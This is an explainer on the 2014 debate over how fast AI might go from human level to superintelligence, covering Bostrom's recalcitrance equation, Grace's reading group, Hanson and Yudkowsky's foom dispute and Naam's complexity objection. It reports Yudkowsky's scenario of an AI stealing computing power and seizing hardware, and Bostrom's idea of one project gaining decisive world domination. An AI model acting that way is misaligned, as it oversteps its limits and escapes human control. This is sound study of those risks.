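# The 2014 debate over a fast intelligence explosion

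## What the 2014 debate was about and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines that are good at designing machines produce better designers, so capability grows faster and faster. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since then about whether it could happen and how fast it would be. The argument became unusually lively between February and November 2014, when a philosopher, an economist, two science-fiction novelists, a group of eminent scientists and a famous industrialist published on the subject, several in direct reply to one another.

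People in the debate disagreed above all about how long it would take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of the University of Oxford, built a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* around this question, and the researcher Katja Grace restated it in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group. The practical worry is whether people would have enough time to act. Over thirty years, legislatures can pass laws and engineers can learn from their failures, but over a weekend, people would have to rely on the precautions that the builders had already taken.

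### Takeoff, foom and the questions they mix together

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far above it. Bostrom measures it from what he calls the human baseline, the intellectual capability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids now available in developed countries. Good's loop needs a machine that can design a computer chip or a learning algorithm, which a representative adult cannot do, so takeoff may begin well before the loop does.

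Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the scheme that summer on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The scheme omits weeks, which Hanson gave as an example of a short time. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

In 2026, people who speak of a "fast" takeoff often mean one that lasts from a few months to a year, which Bostrom called moderate. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer from the years just after his book, keeps to his usage. In its example of a moderate takeoff, computers are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. It uses "fast" only for a change within days or weeks. The textbook of CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, also reserves the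 word for a takeoff of perhaps days or even hours. Two people who both expect an eight-month takeoff can therefore appear to disagree, and a critic who refutes a takeoff lasting hours has not refuted one lasting months.

The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" are older than Bostrom's and less neatly defined. The novelist William Hertling distinguished them by speed in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He wrote that in a hard takeoff, an AI creates ever more intelligent versions of itself and leaves human intellect behind within minutes, days or weeks, while in a soft takeoff, people create a general AI that improves gradually. Brian Tomasik, an essayist concerned mainly with reducing suffering, also distinguished them by how widely the change is spread. His *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term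 Risk, describes a hard takeoff as one in which a single computer or set of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, and a soft takeoff as one in which AI transforms society as a whole in a distributed and continuous way.

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for a takeoff that is both sudden and confined to a single project. Hanson also called this a "local explosion". He meant one machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, that starts out weaker than a single person with ordinary tools and can easily take over the world a few weeks later.

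These terms combine the questions of when human-level AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and whether one project or many will do the improving. Answering one of these questions leaves the others open, and writers in 2014 combined their answers in quite different ways. Despite its title, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay by the novelist Ramez Naam, spent much of its length on speed rather than the date. Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, but thought human-level AI might be twenty or thirty years off rather than a hundred. Tomasik put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at perhaps 75 percent, and expected many sectors of society to change together as it came. Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task, though perhaps only after centuries. He did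 not accept that one small project would get there alone.

Tomasik also doubted that duration was the most useful way to divide the possibilities. He suggested that who will have control matters more to someone who wants to influence the outcome. If a few developers will have control, the best approach is to reach those experts or their corporate or military leaders. If society at large will have control, institutions and non-technical thinkers matter a great deal.

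### Good, Vinge and the 2008 exchange

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the passage that later writers quote, Good did not say how fast this would happen. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this does not refute his argument, because no step in it depends on the date.

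The idea that the explosion would be fast came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He pictured a runaway, perhaps in the blink of an eye. He could describe the world a month or two later, or even a day or two later, only by analogy with the rise of humankind.

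Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, or biological improvements to the brain. All but the last depended largely on better hardware, and he based his dates on the steady progress of hardware up to then. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the design work needed for further improvement, and the intellectual runaway would never come.

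Vinge called the event "the Singularity" because he thought the old models of the world would stop working at that point. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in a remark about accelerating technology, which his colleague Stan Ulam paraphrased. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman intellect. By 2014, Naam complained, people were using the word for the creation of any digital minds, whether or not those minds could rapidly improve themselves. He attributed this largely to the popular books of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Some of the disagreement over whether a singularity was near arose because people meant different things by the word.

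In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in about fifty posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, opened on November 12 with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose managers plan to use their tools to improve their tools and keep the gains to themselves until they can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he discussed Douglas Engelbart's group, a real team that had come close to trying it. The group, which showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, set out to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

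Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed how quickly a competitor's output turns into an input to its own further growth. He put most weight on this factor and believed it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also objected to Hanson's labels. Hanson had written about how "friendly" a dominant team might be, but Yudkowsky reserved that word for the goals of an AI. He proposed "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as the heading for the discussion, which describes their disagreement well.

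Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011. Two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organization where Yudkowsky worked, published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a free book containing the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. That September, a blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that if a superintelligence came at all, it would come gradually and in a decentralized way. He was surprised that Hanson granted even that much.

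### The year 2014

Naam began the 2014 exchange with two guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog. In the first, he explained why he thought no singularity was imminent. In the second, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, he argued mathematically that each gain in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last. Hertling replied on his own site. All three pieces were out by February 15, when SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Hertling says singularity closer than appears, and a brief comment* (2014) directed readers to them.

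The subject reached a national newspaper on May 1, when the British daily *The Independent* published *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote it in response to the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a digital mind. They cited Good and Vinge, called an explosive transition possible, and said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the danger outside four non-profit institutes, including MIRI and Bostrom's own. Tomasik dated the first version of his essay to May 14. Earlier that year, a friend had persuaded him that computing power severely limits human-level machines, and he had moved from Yudkowsky's view toward a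 soft takeoff.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out on July 3, 2014, according to EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014) called it "something of a relief", because until then the debate had largely taken place on internet forums. Hanson read the book the week it became available on Kindle, along with a few dozen reviews. Only two reviewers, both on GoodReads, had raised the objection that mattered most to him, and he made it again later that summer in a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom".

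Then Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book. On August 3 he told his Twitter followers that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message, he hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main one. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted both messages. Users retweeted and favorited the recommendation thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

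Bostrom toured the United States from September 3 to 12. The schedule from the Future of Humanity Institute (2014), which he directed at Oxford, included talks at Microsoft's research laboratory and Google's headquarters. Three days after the tour, Grace opened her reading group on the forum LessWrong on MIRI's behalf. In her announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, she promised a post every Monday on about half a chapter, and the finished series had 29 posts. The group discussed the speed of takeoff in its sixth week, in October. Grace called the argument for a relatively fast takeoff among the most controversial in the book, and she did not think it was sound.

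Musk returned to the subject on October 24, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He called AI perhaps humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared building it to summoning a demon (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, *Time*). He also wanted governments to begin regulating the technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. In November, Edge.org published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought such fears were misplaced, along with written replies from other scientists and technologists.

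### What AI could do, and how the press took it up

The AI systems available during the debate were narrow. Naam thought 2014 was part of AI's golden age, or at least its best period so far, and his main example was Google Search, which used AI to rank documents, filter spam and match advertisements. He also mentioned Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that had beaten champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Hawking and colleagues added the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. Hertling wrote that chess programs on ordinary hardware had been stronger than any human player since 2005. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional at the board game Go in a fair game, but six months later one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

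None of these programs did AI research, so the writers of 2014 had no record of machines improving machines and reasoned from the closest evidence they had. Naam used the chipmaker Intel, which designs its next processors on computers that run on its current ones. Hanson drew on the history of software and on his own nine years as an AI researcher. Grace wanted to know how much a surge of money speeds up a field, so she compared government spending on renewable energy since the 1970s with the technology's progress, and was surprised by how weakly the two were related.

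The press still took up the subject quickly. By mid-September, *Slate* had run an excerpt from Bostrom's book, *Reason* had reviewed it and *The Chronicle of Higher Education* had published a long article. A MetaFilter user collected all three in *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014). In May, Tomasik had written that AI policy would probably be a subject of heavy debate "in the coming decades". In February 2015 he added a note that almost every major news outlet had run at least an article or two on the risk, far sooner than he had imagined.

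Much of the coverage dealt with a different question from Bostrom's. Miles Brundage, who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, noted a run of opinion pieces that claimed to debunk Musk and others by listing what current AI could not do. Those limits bear on when human-level AI will arrive, which Bostrom had allowed might be decades away, but very little on how fast AI would improve afterwards. Hertling found similar confusion in conversations that autumn. He wrote that, thanks to Musk, everyone seemed to be talking about the risks of AI, but people could not agree on which risk they meant, so he put together a nine-question survey to find out.

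## The case for a fast takeoff

Bostrom began his case for a fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* by conceding that no event in history had changed the world as much and as quickly as a fast or even a moderate takeoff would. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He accepted that the base rate for such a change is zero on precedent alone, but he thought that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive. His reasons, in the book's fourth chapter, concern how hard it will be to improve a machine that has reached human level and how much effort will go into improving it.

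He drew the takeoff as a curve of capability against time. It starts at the human baseline, then reaches the civilization baseline, where a machine matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff is complete at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond that. Along the way, the machine may pass the crossover, after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's. He fixed both baselines at their 2014 levels, so they don't rise if people become more capable later.

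### The equation

Bostrom's model of the climb is a single equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. This effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it, and the rest of the world, which contributes things such as better chips and published research. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of gain. If a team doubles its effort and the system improves no faster than before, recalcitrance has doubled.

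Recalcitrance rises when engineers make the easy improvements first, and falls when one improvement makes the next one easier. In Bostrom's example of a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places are left.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on these two quantities. Suppose a system's intelligence rises from 1 to 1,000, and in every case it starts by gaining 1 unit per year.

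| Effort | Recalcitrance | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 9 years | 99 years | 999 years |
| Proportional to intelligence | Constant | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| Proportional to intelligence | Falls as 1/intelligence | 0.9 years | 0.99 years | 0.999 years |

With constant effort and constant recalcitrance, the system gains one unit every year. If effort is proportional to intelligence, the rate of gain equals the current level (dI/dt = I), and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 8.3 months. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, the rate of gain equals the square of the current level (dI/dt = I²). The first doubling then takes six months, the second takes three, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The climb from 100 to 1,000 takes a little over three days, and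 the formula gives an infinite value at one year. No physical system would reach that value, so the formula must stop applying before then.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The two faster cases assume that the system is already past crossover, supplies all the effort itself and spends all its intelligence on self-improvement. They also assume that recalcitrance follows the same pattern over the thousandfold range. The starting rate of 1 unit per year is arbitrary. At 1 unit per day, the exponential climb would take a week, and at 1 unit per decade it would take 69 years. At the rate in the table, both of the faster climbs are moderate takeoffs in Bostrom's sense, not fast ones.

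The arithmetic also assumes that each gain feeds back at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, calls the time one trip around the loop takes the "generation time". It proves that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. The delay also slows growth at finite levels of capability. If the system with falling recalcitrance can upgrade itself only once a year, its capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, so it needs four years to pass 1,000. With monthly upgrades it needs 17 months.

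In his own example, Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant human effort had been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, about the historical pace of chips and software combined. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to capacity. At crossover, the system contributes as much effort as everyone else, which doubles the total effort. The next doubling of capacity then takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

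The weak point is the assumption of constant effort. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, pointed out that chipmakers seem to have put more and more resources into keeping the pace up, which Bostrom had acknowledged in a footnote. If so, steady doubling is poor evidence that recalcitrance falls. Hoffman also calculated that if recalcitrance grows in proportion to intelligence, it exactly cancels the growth in effort, and the climb in the example above takes 999 years again. Even if it grows only as the square root of intelligence, the climb takes about 61 years.

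Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made the same point about linear growth but wrongly claimed that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom wrote that a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately rising recalcitrance, if effort grew quickly enough. But the 61-year figure shows how demanding that condition is when the system's own intelligence is the only source of growing effort. Bostrom therefore needed reasons to think that recalcitrance would be low when a machine matches a person.

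### Why improvement might be easy at human level

The difficulty of reaching human level determines when a takeoff begins, and the difficulty of going further determines its shape. Bostrom called it very unsafe to assume that the later stage is harder because the system is already so capable. His example was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy as software. The first emulation might need hundreds of scanning machines and great advances in interpreting images, but improving an emulation that already runs is a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to one area of the cortex and see what happened, or look for ways to simulate each cell with less computation. They would learn little about the remaining obstacles from the one that had delayed the first emulation.

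Bostrom thought most other ways of raising intelligence were slow. Better diet has already produced most of its gains outside the poorest countries. Genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up. Despite enormous efforts to improve organizations, humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year. He thought machine intelligence was different because a project can improve its algorithms, knowledge and hardware separately, and any one of these might offer large gains for little effort.

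Algorithms are the hardest to judge. If one key insight is missing for a long time while programmers work out everything else, finding it could take a system from below human level to far above it in one step. Bostrom also imagined a system with two parts, one that uses specialized tricks and one that reasons generally. While the general reasoner gives worse answers than the tricks, improving it has no visible effect. Once its answers are better, the whole system suddenly starts to improve as fast as the general reasoner has been improving all along.

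He illustrated the role of knowledge with an imagined machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington program that processed 500 million web pages. Such a machine would think faster and remember more than an adult but know much less, so it might be roughly a person's equal. It could read and master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. It would then know far more than any person, with no change to its algorithms.

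In the short run, adding hardware mostly takes money. Twice the money buys twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies of the program. Bostrom estimated that a project whose system ran on a personal computer could expand it by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Custom chips might add another factor of 10 to 100. Building new factories and improving chip technology would normally take years.

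He used the word "overhang" for stocks of this kind that a new system could draw on all at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the hardware version as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone writes the software. One powerful system would then very soon become many. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, there is no such stock. Bostrom allowed for this too, noting that the first human-level machine might come out of a large project on costly supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply.

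The argument from overhangs depends on developers leaving these resources unused, which Grace doubted they would do. Later practice has supported her on knowledge. Developers trained language models on much of the text of the internet while the models were still well below human level, so the machine Bostrom imagined, which would match a person before it had read the library, did not come about. The missing insight is harder to test, because nobody can know in advance whether one is missing.

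### The village idiot and Einstein

Bostrom also thought people misjudge recalcitrance because they measure intelligence on a human scale, an idea he took from Yudkowsky. People tend to put the village idiot near the bottom of the scale and Einstein near the top. On a scale of all possible minds, the two are close together and far above mice and chimpanzees, because human brains are much alike.

An AI that moved up this scale at a steady pace would spend years passing through the levels of the mouse and the chimpanzee, and observers would dismiss it as stupid because it could not hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. It would then cross the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein in perhaps a month and keep improving. This would look like an explosion to observers, although the pace had not changed. Bostrom concluded that building a machine as smart as the village idiot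 will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human.

This supports two of his claims. It suggests that people may see little progress in systems below human level and so overestimate how hard those systems are to improve. It also suggests that an AI has no special reason to slow down within the human range. It is not evidence that improvement speeds up.

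### Why effort would rise

Even if recalcitrance stays constant, a takeoff can be fast if enough effort goes into it. Bostrom expected effort to grow in two stages. In the first, before crossover, most of it comes from people. As a system starts to look promising, its developers work harder, the project hires more researchers, and investors pay for more computers. The increase would be largest if human-level AI arrived unexpectedly, since a small project might suddenly become the focus of research everywhere, although some of that work would go to its competitors.

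After crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, so each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be extremely short, even seconds in some scenarios, if the gains came from better algorithms or from an overhang and the system did not have to wait for new machines.

Grace described crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and in *Superintelligence 6* she used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from it. Google's employees may spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about half a percent of their working time. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use, it would save 0.05 percent of their working time, and its next round of improvements would come 1.0005 times as fast. That loop would take a very long time to build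 up. If Google also fed its employees, drove them to work and organized their thoughts, and then did all of this 10 percent better, they might become almost 10 percent more productive, and Google would have reached crossover.

She also compared two imaginary projects that start at a tenth the size of the world and initially grow at the same pace. One supplies all its own inputs, and the other relies mostly on the world for them. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly, while the other does not reach crossover until it is as large as the world. A project that keeps buying, borrowing and copying most of what it needs can therefore grow quickly for a long time without reaching crossover.

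### The argument in ten steps

Grace rewrote the chapter as a chain of ten claims, adding the assumptions that she thought it relied on without stating. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, which is true by definition.
2. When AI reaches human level, the recalcitrance of AI research will probably fall or hold steady.
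3. After that point, people will put more optimization power into AI research.
4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay about as high for a while before crossover.
5. **That high ratio will produce explosive growth before crossover, or else crossover is close.** (Grace called this the most controversial step.)
6. So AI will go from human level to crossover within minutes to years.
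7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own growing ability.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So AI will go from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So AI will probably go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years.

Grace cited pages of the book for every step except 4, 5 and 8, the definition and the conclusions. Step 5 matters so much because the self-reinforcing loop does not dominate until crossover. A fast takeoff therefore requires either that people's own efforts produce an explosion before then, which they have not done in other fields, or that the system need only a little more ability to become its own main developer.

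The time from human level to crossover can be calculated from Bostrom's example, which assumes that outside effort alone doubles capacity every 18 months and that recalcitrance keeps falling as capacity rises. If a human-level system supplies a tenth as much effort as everyone outside it, it reaches crossover in about 3.7 years. If it supplies a thousandth as much, it takes about 13.5 years. In both cases the formula gives infinite capacity 18 months after crossover. The length of the whole takeoff therefore depends mostly on how much a human-level machine contributes to AI research compared with everyone else, which Bostrom did not estimate.

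### Yudkowsky's argument about reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013) had already tried to frame the problem in terms of investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that MIRI included in its book of the 2008 debate. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI uses its mental labor to become larger, faster or better designed, and so gains more mental labor. The main question is whether each round yields more than it uses. He cited the philosopher David Chalmers for one version of this condition, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

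To explain the threshold, Yudkowsky described the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which took place in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago on December 2, 1942. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then leveled off because k was still below 1. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The growth was this slow because atoms release 0.6 percent of the neutrons after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting these delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium, but used the example to show that a small change in the rate of return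 can determine whether a process dies out or runs away, and that the delay in each round determines how fast it grows.

Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, because most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. For example, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work might get back about 6.9, and reinvesting those would raise the total return only to about 6.91. In an "intelligence combustion", k is barely above 1, as it has been for the world economy during decades of roughly exponential growth. AI speeds up growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short.

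Yudkowsky drew his main evidence for an explosion from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so large gains in mental ability did not require exponentially more natural selection. In a footnote he called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" but said his fuller analysis reached roughly the same conclusion. The comparison is evidence against a barrier to progress somewhere below human level, but it is weaker evidence about what lies above, and gains that came easily through natural selection may be hard for engineers to achieve.

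Yudkowsky's reply to the comparison with the economy is stronger. Agriculture, science and computers all brought compound returns, but people could never use those returns to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for the brain. The intelligence of each worker therefore hardly changed as the economy grew. An AI could reinvest in these things, so Yudkowsky expected its growth curve to be much steeper. He added that a capable AI, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around whatever slows it down. If chips are expensive, it can rewrite its software, and it may steal computing power if its goals do not rule that out.

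In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first improves its own code and gets hold of far more hardware. It then becomes smart enough to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom proteins from online laboratories and uses them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, so that step turned out not to require general intelligence. The rest of the scenario depends on returns that nobody had measured in 2013. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and asked for formal models of the returns, explicit enough that historical evidence could prove some of them wrong.

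### From speed to a decisive lead

Speed mattered to Bostrom partly because it affects who gains control. In his next chapter he asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The project might use this lead to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a dominant AI or a world democracy.

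He compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rivals. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the first satellite, the leading superpower led the other by about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A moderate takeoff could have either result.

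Even if two projects' takeoffs overlap, the leader may end up far ahead, because progress speeds up near the end. Bostrom supposed that one project starts six months before its nearest rival, and that each needs nine months to get from the human baseline to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader would then reach strong superintelligence three months before the rival reached crossover. He compared the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and starts down the other side.

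Followers can usually narrow the gap by copying the leader. Bostrom gave reasons why this might work less well with AI. A rival that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods or be able to run them on its older technology. Competitors can hire or bribe a company's disgruntled employees, but the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own. Pure ideas can also be kept secret. British government cryptographers found two of the central methods of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

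Hoffman pointed out that this argument holds only if self-improvement is the quickest way for a project to advance. If an AI can get smarter faster by selling its services and buying what others make, its progress depends on that of the wider economy, and it is less likely to leave everyone behind. In Hoffman's simplest model, which gives equal weight to purchased hardware and private software, the AI does best by spending exactly half its effort earning money for hardware.

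### A definition without a unit

Critics have objected that Bostrom's equation cannot be wrong, because it defines recalcitrance as effort divided by progress, so any rate of progress fits. This is correct, and Bostrom did not hide it. He called the expression merely qualitative and explained how to calculate recalcitrance from effort and progress. The equation is useful for separating a claim about how hard the work is from a claim about how much work people and machines will do, and evidence can count against either claim. The case for speed depends on steps 2 to 5, 7 and 8 in Grace's version, any of which could be false.

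Benthall made the more serious complaint that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, though he still found the model useful for bringing out intuitions. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thought that settling the dispute would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved, and that such an account might not appear.

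Chalmers had answered part of this before the book appeared. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), he argued that it is enough for machines to have some capacity that can amplify itself and that goes along with other capacities people care about. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. The explosion does not require a single general quantity called intelligence.

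Without an agreed unit, however, the shape of a growth curve means little. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of players' strength. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Likewise, the 6.9-year climb in the table is exponential in one unit and linear in another.

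Some claims about the growth of machine capability do not depend on the unit used to measure it. If capability grows without limit by a certain date on one scale, it also does so on any other scale that rises without limit along with the first. More usefully for Bostrom, the length of a takeoff does not depend on the unit either, because he defined a takeoff as the period between a machine matching a person and surpassing humanity combined. Measuring it requires only being able to tell when each happens.

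The comparison between the village idiot and Einstein needs a unit because it is a claim about distance. Ranking minds from mouse to Einstein does not show how far apart they are. One could measure the distance by the effort needed to get from one to the other, but that effort is recalcitrance, which the comparison was supposed to help estimate.

Many later models avoid the difficulty by measuring computational efficiency, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. If AI can already do research as well as people, doubling its efficiency is like doubling the number of researchers, and the question is then whether those researchers will find the next doubling sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labor explosion, because it adds researchers without making them smarter. It treats such models as something of a lower bound, since the AI could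 also work on becoming more intelligent.

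## The objection that intelligence gets harder to improve

In February 2014 Ramez Naam argued that a machine able to improve itself would soon stop getting much better, because each gain in intelligence takes more work than the last. He borrowed the argument from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If the work grows linearly, doubling the size doubles the work. If it grows with the square of the size, doubling the size quadruples the work. If it grows exponentially, each added unit of size multiplies the work again, and even fairly small problems become impractical to solve.

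Naam thought that most interesting real-world problems were much harder than linear ones. He pointed to computational chemistry, which began in the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then, but chemists still cannot exactly solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for systems of more than a few electrons. They use approximations, and even with the fastest and least accurate of these, computing time grows with the square of the system's size. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind might likewise grow with the square of its intelligence.

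### An AI that levels off

Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it, so if the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2. The team needed one round of work to build it. The AI does twice as much work per round, but under the N² rule the work required grows with the square of the intelligence being built, so the AI can reach 2 × √2, or 2.83. That is 41 percent above its own level (Naam rounded this to 40). The next AI reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 percent. The one after that reaches 3.67, a gain of 9 percent, and the series levels off at 4.

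The first version of Naam's essay said the new AI would be only 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, a figure the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The updated essay gives the 40 percent gain instead. Both figures come from the square root of 2, about 1.41, but they rest on different assumptions about what one round of work achieves. The 41 percent gain assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can produce a mind of intelligence 2 in one round, as the team did. The 70 percent figure follows if a designer of intelligence 1 can produce only a mind of intelligence 1, because an AI of intelligence 2 then produces a mind of 1.41, which is 71 percent of its own level. But on that assumption the team could not have built the AI in one round either. Gwern made the simpler objection that an AI can copy itself with almost no effort, which gives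 it a successor 100 percent as intelligent.

Naam's follow-up essay included a chart by Paul Baumbart, a reader who had modeled AI self-improvement in a spreadsheet. Baumbart defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, assumed that an entity with an intelligence of 1 can create one with an intelligence of 2, and tried different rules for how the difficulty grows. Almost every non-linear rule made intelligence converge. The chart left out general improvements in computers, but Naam said it did include hardware that the AI designed for itself. He thought it quite possible that raising intelligence was exponentially hard, like finding the exact shortest route through a list of cities.

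The height of the ceiling depends heavily on how fast the difficulty of designing a mind grows with its intelligence. If designing a mind of intelligence N has a difficulty of N^p, the series levels off at 2^(p/(p−1)). The ceiling is 2.8 with p = 3, and with p = 2 it is Naam's 4. An exponential rule puts it at about 3.1. It rises to 8 with p = 1.5 and 64 with p = 1.2. With p = 1.1 it is 2,048, about a thousand times the intelligence of the AI that began the series. Naam allowed for this when he wrote that a takeoff requires difficulty that grows "linearly or very close to linearly".

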